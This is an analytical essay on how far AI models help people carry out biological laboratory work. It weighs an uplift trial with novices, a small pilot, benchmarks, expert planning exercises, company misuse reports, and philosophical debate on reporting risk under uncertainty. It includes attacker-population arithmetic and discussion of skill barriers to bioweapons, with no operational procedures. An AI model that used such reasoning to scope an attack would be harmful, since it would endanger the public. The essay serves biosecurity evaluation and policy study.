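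A rough calculation shows how much difference better advice might make. If all 60 people who requested materials had made a workable choice, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This is an optimistic scenario for one task, and nobody has tested it with people in a laboratory. But it shows that the mid-2025 result could change a great deal without novices improving their manual skills.

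The cell-growing results are also evidence against a simple skill barrier. Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be hard because people traditionally learn the technique from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher or AI. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people can learn basic bench skills in days or weeks, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They also work at SecureBio, and Mak is an author of both pieces, so their essay is not independent support for the reanalysis. The trial's success rates fit their distinction, but most people in both groups failed the harder tasks, and nobody has published a similar breakdown of why people failed at virus production.

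### The Los Alamos pilot

The ten-person study by Romero-Severson and colleagues is the only other published laboratory comparison with detailed results. Nearly all of the AI group's advantage on the first attempt came on the second day of the three-day task. All five people with AI and four of the five without it completed the first day's work. On the second day, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the four remaining without it. Everyone who reached the third day finished.

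When participants got stuck, an expert offered help, which might mean improving a prompt or giving brief guidance before a second attempt. This helped show where people had trouble, but it makes the success rates harder to interpret because a real beginner would have no expert to help. After two attempts, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the other group. It describes one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, but reports a total of three.

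The pilot's observations are more useful than its totals. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could handle audio and video kept telling people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The o1 model used in the final study didn't have this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that future studies should record in detail how people succeed and fail rather than aim for statistical significance.

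Still, by the method applied above to the larger trial, the smaller study's first-attempt results are about twice as likely if AI triples the odds of success as if it makes no difference. Combining the two studies would reduce the evidence against a tripling from about 6 to 1 to about 3 to 1, and the evidence against a doubling from 2.4 to 1 to 1.4 to 1. Ten people can have this much influence only because the larger trial had so few successes. The calculation assumes that both studies measured the same effect, which is doubtful because they used different models and tasks and only one offered expert help. Even so, it is a reason not to treat the larger trial as conclusive.

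### What the trial left out, and whether experts matter more

Hong and colleagues left obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project out of the large trial, and they simplified some of the tasks. The trial therefore probably overstates how many novices could complete a whole project in eight weeks. It may or may not overstate uplift, because AI might help more or less with the omitted parts than with the tasks tested. A determined attacker could also work for longer, join a team or ask people for advice, and any of these might change how much AI adds.

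The trial's most disputed omission is people with training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Experts know what to ask and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. Many novices in the DNA task apparently did not notice wrong answers. If experts benefit from each improvement in the models before novices do, a trial with novices will detect the danger late.

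Two past cases give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific training. The FBI attributed the 2001 letter attacks, which killed five people in the United States, to a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory. On this view, the most worrying people are those who already have some of the necessary skills and are held back by a few specific gaps.

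One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a mass-casualty attack if they could, and that a country of 300 million people has 200,000 with doctorates in biology. It would have about 300 potential attackers without a doctorate and 0.2 with one. Novices would account for more successful attacks unless an expert was at least 1,500 times as likely to succeed. But this assumes that dangerous intentions are equally common in both groups, which is a guess.

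Another reply is that experts have less to gain from AI because they can already do much of the work. But the risk AI adds through each group depends on how much it raises that group's chance of success, multiplied by the number of people who might try. Suppose AI raises an expert's chance of completing a weapon from 10% to 20%, and a novice's from zero to 0.01%. With the same invented numbers of attackers, the expected number of successful attacks rises by a similar amount for each group, 0.02 because of experts and 0.03 because of novices. A trial of a few hundred experts working on a harmless equivalent would probably reveal the doubling from 10% to 20%, but no feasible trial could detect the novices' increase of one in ten thousand.

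This favours running trials with experts, even for someone who thinks novices pose the greater danger. Expert trials could give an earlier warning, and their success rates would be high enough to compare. Novice trials remain relevant to CB-1 and similar thresholds for people with basic training, but they provide very little evidence about CB-2, where the concern is rare expertise.

The large trial can't show whether AI helps experienced people more than beginners. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed the effect of AI on participants' ability to grow cells. But they deliberately recruited beginners, 84% of whom scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience, so they could compare novices only with slightly more experienced novices.

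Experts would be harder to compare because they differ so much. A researcher with three years of practice and a professor with twenty are both experts, and in a small trial, chance could easily put more of the stronger ones in one group. One solution is to have each person do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the results. Half would start with AI and half without, so that practice gained on the first task did not favour either condition. This design needs fewer people, but it requires two equally difficult tasks and works badly if what people learn from AI in the first task helps them in the second.

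### How quickly the result goes out of date

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to METR (2026). Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. They say the effect could grow with better models, more experienced users and software that connects models to laboratory tools.

An old result still provides some information about a new model, but less as models improve. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that mid-2025 models tripled a novice's odds of success, and the trial lowered this to 1.8%. They also think that, if the 2025 models did not have this effect, there is a 20% chance that improvements since then have produced it. Their estimate for a current model should be about 21% (1.8% plus a fifth of the remaining 98.2%), compared with 28% without the trial. The trial therefore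 reduces their estimate for the old models by about four fifths, but their estimate for the current one by only about a quarter.

The 20% figure is invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. The reanalysis gives a reason not to set the figure close to zero, since newer models avoid some of the errors that held people back. But better advice from a model is only proxy evidence until someone tries to follow it in a laboratory.

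The internet group's results should stay useful for longer. Before the trial, people disagreed widely about how many novices could do this work without AI, and METR considers the measured baseline one of the trial's main contributions. Researchers could compare later groups with this baseline, but without random assignment, differences in recruitment or laboratory conditions could look like an effect of AI. A new trial would therefore still need its own group without AI.

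No repeat of the trial with newer models had appeared by early December 2026, although Active Site has said it will repeat and refine the method. METR raises the possibility of a continuous trial that would recruit new participants as companies release new models. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

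## Judging laboratory risk from indirect evidence

Until someone repeats the laboratory trial with current models, anyone estimating how much those models help with laboratory work has to rely on proxy evidence. Proxies are measures thought to correlate with the real outcome, such as test scores or the quality of written plans. Researchers and developers have published a lot of this evidence, and some of it is much more useful than the rest.

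### What makes a proxy informative

A proxy is informative if it is more likely to suggest danger when the real risk is high than when the risk is low. An informative proxy can still be much better at showing safety than at showing danger.

Suppose a model that can give novices serious help in the laboratory would have a 98% chance of beating experts on a virology test, because it could hardly guide someone through work it didn't understand. A model that can't might still have a 60% chance, because answering questions is easier than guiding a beginner. By Bayes' rule, beating the experts multiplies the odds that the model can give serious help by 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6, which raises a 10% estimate to about 15%. Failing to beat them multiplies the odds by 0.02/0.40, or 0.05, which lowers the 10% estimate to about 0.6%.

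In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached the same conclusion without the arithmetic. They think a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a strong score is highly ambiguous.

Once every new model passes a test, harmless models pass it as reliably as dangerous ones, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help much, because a model that does well on one written biology test usually does well on the others. Multiplying the odds by 1.6 for each of three high scores would raise the estimate from 10% to more than 30%, which is too high because the second and third scores add little to the first.

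### Four known steps and one unknown

If a project has five independent steps that must all succeed, and each has a 90% chance of success, the project has a 59% chance of success (0.9⁵).

Now suppose there is good evidence about four of the steps but none about the fifth, whose chance of success could be anywhere from 5% to 90%. The project's chance of success is then anywhere from about 3% to 59%. More evidence about the four known steps can't narrow this range much, because even if those steps were certain to succeed, the project's chance would still lie between 5% and 90%.

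To see the effect on uplift in the same example, suppose that AI raises the chance of success at each of the four known steps from 50% to 90% but doesn't change it at the fifth.

| Chance of success at the fifth step | Whole project without AI | Whole project with AI | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 3 |
| 25% | 1.6% | 16% | 15 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 33% | 30 |
| 90% | 5.6% | 59% | 53 |

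In every row, AI makes success 10.5 times as likely, because the fifth step affects both columns equally. The number of extra successes depends on the last column, which varies almost twentyfold. Evidence about the known steps can therefore give a good estimate of relative uplift but leave expected harm very uncertain.

In a real project, people who are good at four steps are probably better than average at the fifth, so multiplying the average success rates makes the estimated chance of success too low. People can also retry a step that fails. If a step works 5% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in 20 independent attempts is 64%, which would raise the project's chance of success in the first row from 3.3% to 42%. But the attempts aren't independent if someone keeps failing for the same unrecognised reason.

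### Test scores, with and without a person

The best-known proxy is the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 outperformed 94% of experts. Each question describes a laboratory problem, often with an image, and test-takers must select all the true statements from a list. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model scored 57.4% in April. Anthropic reported similar scores for its successors, 56% for Claude Mythos 5 in June and 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, on a slightly updated version of the test.

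SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern at OpenAI. The model, released in November, was highly capable on SecureBio's biology benchmarks, but its results were mixed compared with earlier models, with no distinct jump.

The experts get almost four in five of these questions wrong, yet they work successfully in virology laboratories. The questions are deliberately hard, and at the bench experts can look at their own samples, repeat an experiment and ask a colleague. A model that scores more than twice as high as they do therefore isn't necessarily more than twice as useful in a laboratory.

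Benchmarks also leave out the person using the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, from February 2026, gave eight sets of biology tasks to 57 novices, who had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds, could program, and typically did one long task under just one of these conditions.

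The study's fourfold gain in accuracy had a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Four of the task sets had scores from experts who had used only the internet, and novices with AI outscored the experts on three of them. That comparison probably overstates the novices' relative ability, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. Uplift could therefore grow without any improvement in the models, as people learn to use them well. But this result also suggests that a novice could do well on these tasks just by copying the model's answers, and a novice can't handle a sample that way.

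The novices in the computer-based study used several of the same models as participants in the 153-person laboratory trial, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. In the laboratory trial, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely, and the upper end of the 95% interval was 2.62. The people and tasks in the two studies were too different to calculate how much of the uplift measured on a computer carries over to the laboratory. Still, the comparison is the best sign so far that much of it can disappear there.

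### Plans written by biologists

Written plans are a more demanding proxy than test questions because the writer has to get many connected things right. For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorate-level training 16 hours to plan a difficult piece of virology that scientists had already published. None of the biologists had expertise in weapons or defence. Graders marked each plan out of 96 points and checked it for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

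The 12 people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than the six with only the internet. Their plans averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody produced a complete plan. Even the best had two critical failures, and ten of the 12 plans written with Mythos Preview had at least four. The model did about as well on its own, averaging 4.0 failures over five attempts.

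These 18 checks resemble the chain of steps. A plan with 4.3 failures passes about 76% of the checks. If the checks were independent and equally hard, a plan with that pass rate would pass all 18 only 0.7% of the time. For Opus 4.6, the figure would be about 0.03%. Anthropic had set an average of 1.8 failures as its threshold for a notable result. At that level, about 15% of plans would pass every check, and halving the average to 0.9 failures would raise this to 40%.

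Average quality can improve a lot while complete plans remain very rare, and then a similar improvement can make them common. This pattern probably holds even though the real checks are neither independent nor equally hard. The absence of a complete plan is therefore less reassuring about the next model than about the one tested. However, Anthropic stresses that even a perfect plan would be hard to carry out.

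Groups this small also give erratic results. In an earlier trial, ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had the same 16 hours but could spread them over four days instead of three. Either the extra day or chance could have outweighed any improvement in the model.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to devise their own plans for a catastrophe. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and that the results were similar to those for earlier models. In June, five teams of non-experts tried a similar exercise with Mythos 5, and every plan they produced had at least one critical gap.

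Two harmless exercises gave more worrying results. In one, held in June, Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with people skilled at using AI. It asked each pair to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs outperformed every specialist pair. The pairs took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic considered this the strongest sign in any of its tests that the model might substitute for rare expertise.

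The company repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. The specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Together, the two exercises suggest that specialist knowledge gave little if any advantage once everyone had the model. No team worked without the model, so the exercises don't show how far ahead the specialists would otherwise have been, or whether the model removed their advantage. Graders also estimated the 72.5 days without timing anyone doing the work unaided.

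Anthropic also collects direct ratings from experts. More than a dozen tried to develop threats with Mythos Preview and then rated its help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Several thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them suggested this may be because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. If so, ratings are least reliable for the users who seem to benefit most.

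### Proxies that come closer to the bench

Newer tests try to include more of what makes laboratory work difficult. Liu, Ho and colleagues argue that most biology benchmarks ask narrow knowledge questions, whereas real research is often ambiguous. Their benchmark, *LifeSciBench*, has 750 tasks written by experts. OpenAI makes a similar case for BioBasicsBench, its benchmark of routine laboratory tasks. Earlier tests used charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which tend to be clear, but everyday laboratory work also produces failed experiments, unclear images and contradictory observations.

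BioBasicsBench should better indicate how useful a model is to someone whose experiment has gone wrong, since that person needs help with messy results. But each task begins with data that somebody has already collected. A beginner might photograph the wrong thing or fail to notice that anything is wrong, and the benchmark can't detect either problem.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 describes two further approaches. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the card's account of a test called Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI obtained 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the answers during training. The test is still run on a computer, but physical experiments determine the right answers. But with only 21 results, a few lucky guesses could change the score noticeably.

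The other is a simulated laboratory built by Sequitur Research. GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a project that would take several weeks in reality, using harmless organisms. Without further guidance, it designed the experiment, operated simulated instruments, handled samples, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so a good result would be weak evidence about work in a poorly equipped one.

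A simulation can include only the difficulties that its designers thought of and could describe. Tacit knowledge is hard to describe, so the software may omit the mistakes that most often defeat beginners. The test also has no agreed threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet have one for "concerning uplift", which makes it hard to judge how much any score should change an estimate of risk.

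A more realistic task doesn't help if the scoring is poor. In September, Anthropic said it planned to retire an automated DNA design test because it increasingly doubted that the scores were a good indication of whether a design would work. The grader could reject valid designs and accept ones that would fail in a laboratory.

### How strong a barrier is tacit knowledge?

The unknown fifth step in the example could be anything the proxies leave out, and many sceptics think the most important omission is hands-on skill. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of weapons programmes, argues this in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She examined several state programmes and Aum Shinrikyo, and interviewed former weapons scientists from the Soviet Union and the United States. She found that besides money, materials and documents, successful programmes needed experienced people who worked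 together for years under competent managers. Scientists who received written procedures from another site often struggled to reproduce its results without help from its staff. If she is right, failed programmes often already had what a model would provide by giving perfect instructions.

Jia and colleagues reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They draw on an existing classification in which "weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. "Somatic" knowledge is muscle memory and other physical skill, and "communal" knowledge is spread across a team. They argue that the important questions for security are how hard each skill is to acquire and whether a dangerous outcome requires it.

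Jia and colleagues argue from two premises. The first is that ordinary people can learn basic laboratory skills. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in a competition to engineer biological systems. The second is that the simplest forms of misuse would require only basic skills. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they doubt that every attacker would need it.

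A sceptic can reply to the first premise that most of these students had teachers, colleagues and equipped laboratories. Ouagrham-Gormley considers this kind of support essential, and someone working secretly might not have it. The mixed results of the laboratory trial don't settle whether such support is necessary.

The second premise matters more and is much harder to check. Public evidence can't establish how much skill the simplest form of misuse would require, and nobody could responsibly publish a detailed analysis. Readers without access to classified work must therefore rely on experts who disagree with one another.

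The historical argument also has weaknesses. It is based on few programmes, and the state programmes among them had much larger ambitions than an individual might have, so their difficulty with large-scale production does not show that a smaller project would be equally difficult. All these programmes also predate modern AI, which may provide some of the knowledge they lacked. Anthropic argues that the internet is full of contradictory information and can't help in real time when something goes wrong. A sufficiently advanced model could pick out the reliable information and, when something goes wrong, explain practical details that are otherwise hard to find.

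High scores on the Virology Capabilities Test support part of Anthropic's argument, because the test's questions were designed to draw on tacit knowledge about troubleshooting. But a question with an agreed answer can test only knowledge that someone has put into words. The scores are therefore good evidence that models have "weak" tacit knowledge, the kind that can be put into words, but almost no evidence about whether a user can acquire the physical skills or do without a team.

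Ho and Berg suspect that sceptics exaggerate the importance of physical skill in particular. Virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses treat it as one obstacle among several. Another is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to arrange without attracting attention. Existing tests barely cover either skill or access, though many people already have access through their work.

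Some of the disagreement comes from using "barrier" in two senses. Ouagrham-Gormley explains why past programmes mostly failed, while Jia and colleagues ask whether a government should rely on inexperience to prevent an attack. A barrier that stops 95% of people is strong, but if a thousand people try, about 50 will get past it.

The disagreement also depends on whom one counts as skilled. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed to make a dangerous biological agent. That is less than a quarter of the number who earn relevant degrees in the United States each year. Both figures could be correct because they refer to different levels of skill and access. If the lower level is sufficient, the value for the fifth step should be much higher.

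### Criticism of the tests and what has changed

Peppin and colleagues examined whether researchers had a sound threat model, meaning an account of how AI would lead to harm, and a reliable way to test it. They thought the published work fell short on both counts. They reviewed four studies of whether chatbots help people find information and plan an attack:

- A classroom exercise with about ten students suggested that chatbots could help, but it had no comparison group using only the internet.
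- A RAND study with 45 participants found no statistically significant uplift.
- OpenAI's study of 100 biologists and students also found no statistically significant uplift.
- Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not specify how many people took part.

The same contractor was involved in the last three. None of the four showed how better information would affect the later stages of an attack, which also require materials, equipment and skill. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support popular concern about AI and biology. They recommended studying the whole chain of events, with clear comparison groups and realistic tasks.

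Part of this conclusion is out of date, because later results show that novices and trained biologists do much better on written tasks with AI than without it. The criticism of threat models has held up better. The laboratory trial tested later stages of the work, but the planning trials used different people, tasks and models, so these studies can't show whether the people who wrote better plans would also have done better in the laboratory.

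In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined biological risk testing at eight AI companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Of the three most common sets, only the Virology Capabilities Test still left models much room to improve. Another set asked models to find errors that its designers had inserted into published procedures. Ho and Berg doubted that these errors resembled real mistakes, and pointed out that a real user could look up the correct procedure. Four of the companies, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had apparently published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

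Ho and Berg also found that companies described many of their other tests too vaguely for outsiders to interpret. In Anthropic's planning trial for Claude 4, for example, the threshold for significant additional risk was five times the internet group's score of 25%, which would seem to require a score of 125%. Anthropic had not explained whether such a score was possible. Ho and Berg thought that security concerns, which may justify withholding some details, could not explain everything the companies left out. They noted that a company has an incentive to test too little, because finding a danger creates extra work.

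Reporting has improved somewhat, and Anthropic's 2026 system card gives the number of people in each group, the average number of critical failures and the result the company would have considered notable. Readers can use these figures for calculations like the one above, though outsiders cannot check the marking scheme or the plans.

The shortage of hard tests has worsened. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview had reached the limits of many of the company's most concrete, objectively scored tests across all types of risk. The company now relies more on trends and on people's impressions of the model, which it acknowledges are noisy or subjective. Outsiders therefore have fewer informative scores and must take more expert judgements on trust.

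Ho and Berg recommended physical uplift studies to address the sceptics' objections, but warned that such studies could also overstate or understate what an attacker would gain. A laboratory trial is therefore also a proxy for the risk of an attack, though a closer one than a benchmark.

### Evidence from observed misuse

Reports of misuse describe people pursuing their own aims, so they avoid one of the main problems with recruited volunteers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes biological misuse among seven areas of harm. Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that the five biological cases involved scientists using Claude for research that could have supported weapons development.

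Anthropic could not determine whether any of this research had a harmful purpose. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company erred on the side of caution because missing a real threat could have severe consequences. Those consequences may justify closing an account, but they don't make the user more likely to be building a weapon.

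Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the cases could not establish a link to any state weapons programme. The research concerned existing threats to public health, which scientists have ordinary reasons to study. Some of the users had concealed their identity or location, which could indicate a secret programme or could mean that researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude wanted the best available tool. To distinguish these explanations, Koblentz would look at the researchers' publications, funding and institutions, and at other evidence of a weapons programme in the country.

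The five cases are weak evidence of weapons work. A company searching a huge number of conversations would probably find a few worrying ones even if every user were a legitimate scientist. Anthropic also chose to publish these cases because they were notable, and says they "aren't typical misuse". A separate 30-day search gives a better idea of the background. According to Gounder, Anthropic found about 35 biological research efforts connected to what it called "adversarial state institutions". Most were ordinary civilian science, and the company did not say how many of the others had notable potential for harm.

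The cases show that people with scientific training, the group missing from published laboratory trials, are using AI for sensitive biology. But Anthropic can see only what users do with its own models, so it can't tell whether anyone's laboratory work succeeded or whether Claude made a difference. None of the biological cases involved the company's most capable models, so they are weak evidence of what those models could add.

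Misuse reports may be most useful for estimating how many people might attempt an attack, which no laboratory trial can measure. But the five cases may all have been legitimate research, so they do not yet establish even a minimum for that number.

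## Changing the probability estimate or changing the response

An evaluator who wants to be cautious about a model that nobody has tested in a laboratory can either report a higher probability of danger because the data are missing, or report their best estimate and ask for safeguards at a lower probability than usual. People call both "erring on the side of caution", and both can lead to the same safeguards, but reporting a higher probability misstates what the evaluator believes.

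### One decision reached in two ways

Suppose two companies have similar models, and evaluators at both think there is a 10% chance that their model gives novices serious help in the laboratory. Neither company has run a trial, and both normally require safeguards when the estimate reaches 25%. Company A's evaluator, uneasy about the missing trial, reports 30%, so the model gets safeguards. Company B's evaluator reports 10%, but the company lowers its threshold to 5% for models without a trial, so its model gets safeguards too.

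Both companies then run a trial with 80% power, and neither finds an effect. As in the earlier example, that result should lower a 10% estimate to 2.3%, which is what Company B reports. Company A no longer has a reason to exaggerate, so it also reports 2.3%, down from 30%. Anyone who takes Company A's two figures at face value will conclude that the trial gave 18 to 1 evidence against serious help, when the true figure was less than 5 to 1.

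The 30% can also mislead people outside the company. A health ministry might use it to decide whether to fund AI safeguards or disease surveillance, without knowing that two thirds of it came from one evaluator's unease. And if Company A treats many models this way, it will predict three times as many dangerous models as there are.

Company A could have avoided most of this by calling the 30% a cautious upper figure and giving the 10% as well. By contrast, an evaluator who raises the estimate because a developer seems to have avoided a test believes the new number.

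### Who decides how sure is sure enough

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists should let the harm a mistake would do affect their conclusions. The debate is about inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument that they can't avoid it:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
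2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

Scientists therefore make ethical judgements as part of doing science. Rudner gave the example of factory checks, where we would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

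Rudner argued that reporting a probability takes the same kind of judgement as deciding whether it is high enough, because a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%. On his account, scientists would still make such a judgement if they only reported the probability and let someone else decide.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended the reply anyway. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs to be surer of this than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the batch will give at least one of them the wrong advice. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is wrong for anyone with less at stake. If the scientist reports a probability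 instead, both the doctor and the vet can use it.

Jeffrey denied that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about it, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal. The objection seems less serious in practice. An evaluator who reports 10% could have been almost as comfortable with 9% or 12%, and few decisions would change. Having to choose between "safe" and "dangerous" makes the evaluator take a much larger judgement on the reader's behalf.

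A stronger objection is that values have already affected the number by the time anyone reports it. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) shows this with research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years. Pathologists later classified the same slides of rat liver twice more, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and once at the request of the paper industry, and the tumour counts differed each time. In the last review, seven pathologists could not agree and decided by majority vote.

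A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, but calling them all malignant will raise false alarms. Douglas argues that pathologists should consider which mistake would be worse, because their counts of malignant growths affect how strictly governments regulate dioxin. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the last review.

The scientists also disagreed about the lowest dose, which had no statistically significant effect. Some concluded that low doses were safe, and others that the study, with about 50 rats in each group, was too small to tell. It could not have detected cancer in an extra 1% of animals, though regulators would care about an increase that size in a population of millions. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed roughly 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

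An official who receives only a final estimate doesn't know about these choices, so can't apply different values to them. Evaluators of AI models make similar choices. In Anthropic's planning trials, graders had to decide which flaws in a plan were critical, and Hong and colleagues had to decide whether to count people who dropped out of the laboratory trial as failures. Hong and colleagues reported the main comparison both ways, so readers can see whether the choice affects the result. But a study can involve dozens of choices, too many to report every combination, so the estimate will still reflect some of the evaluators' values.

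Douglas's argument therefore limits Jeffrey's division of labour, but it doesn't justify what Company A's evaluator did. Her argument covers choices that the evidence leaves open, such as how to classify an ambiguous slide. She agrees that wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it, and the same goes for fearing it. An evaluator who has made all those choices and believes the probability is 10% has no grounds for reporting 30%.

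### What an evaluator means by "cannot rule out"

Steele (2012) argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policymakers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, even though critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument. One reason is that the person asking often wants the answer in a fixed form. If the only options are "low", "medium" and "high", the adviser has to decide which way to round.

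Evaluators at AI companies face this problem when a safety policy requires them to decide whether they can rule out that a model is dangerous. No test brings the probability of danger down to zero, so ruling it out can only mean judging that the probability is below some threshold. An evaluator who estimates a 10% probability can rule out danger if the threshold is 20%, but not if it is 5%.

Rudner's argument applies well here. Anyone who writes "cannot rule out" has decided how much certainty is enough, and that decision should depend on how much harm a dangerous model could do. Jeffrey's objection also applies, because the sentence's readers will face different decisions. The company is deciding on safeguards, a vaccine laboratory may want an exemption from them, and a government may be comparing this risk with others. They need different standards of certainty, and none of them can infer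 a 10% probability from "cannot rule out".

An evaluator who has to use the phrase can put the missing information next to it. For example, they could report a 10% chance that the model gives novices serious help, against a 5% limit set by the company's board. They could add that there has been no laboratory trial, and that grading borderline plans more leniently would raise the estimate to 14%. Readers can then see that the board is responsible for the limit and the evaluator for the estimate.

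### The case for cautious estimates

Chemical regulators have been deliberately cautious in both ways for decades. To set a limit for people, they commonly take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by 100. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and another for some people being more sensitive than others. Since 1996, US law has required a further factor of ten for pesticides in food, to protect children, unless reliable data show that a different margin would be safe. Missing data therefore lower the permitted dose without anyone having to claim that the pesticide is more poisonous than they think.

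For cancer, the EPA instead put much of the caution into the risk estimate. A 1994 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes how the agency filled gaps in knowledge with standard assumptions, or "default options". The EPA chose defaults that were unlikely to understate the danger and called the result a "plausible upper bound" on the risk.

Adam Finkel defended this approach in an appendix to the report, *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*. He compared it to allowing extra time to get to the airport, because arriving ten minutes late is much worse than arriving ten minutes early. He argued that the public would likewise rather spend too much on reducing a risk than lose lives by underestimating it. This is a good reason to act cautiously, but acting cautiously doesn't require a higher estimate of the risk,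 just as a traveller can leave early without expecting a longer journey.

Finkel's mathematical argument is harder to answer. Suppose that a risk follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that it has about a two in three chance of being within a factor of ten of its median. The average is then about 14 times the median, because the high values are so much larger than the low ones. The 90th percentile is about 19 times the median. An estimate that looks very cautious can therefore be close to the average, and someone who reports the median as a "best estimate" will greatly understate the expected harm.

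A best estimate should be an average over all the probabilities the evaluator thinks possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If they think a model's chance of causing a disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9%, their estimate should be 5%. This average already accounts for the uncertainty, so the uncertainty is not a reason to raise the estimate.

A rebuttal in the same report, *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, objects that giving officials a single cautious number in effect lets the people who chose the assumptions set the policy. It returns to the airport example and suggests telling travellers that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20% chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes, so that they can choose their own margin.

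The rebuttal also describes how the upper bound on formaldehyde's cancer risk at one level of exposure fell as specific data replaced the defaults, from 1.6% to 0.28% and then to 0.033%, about a fiftieth of the original figure. According to *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, an article in the magazine *Resources* from around 1989, every proposed re-evaluation up to then had lowered the estimated risk, generally about tenfold.

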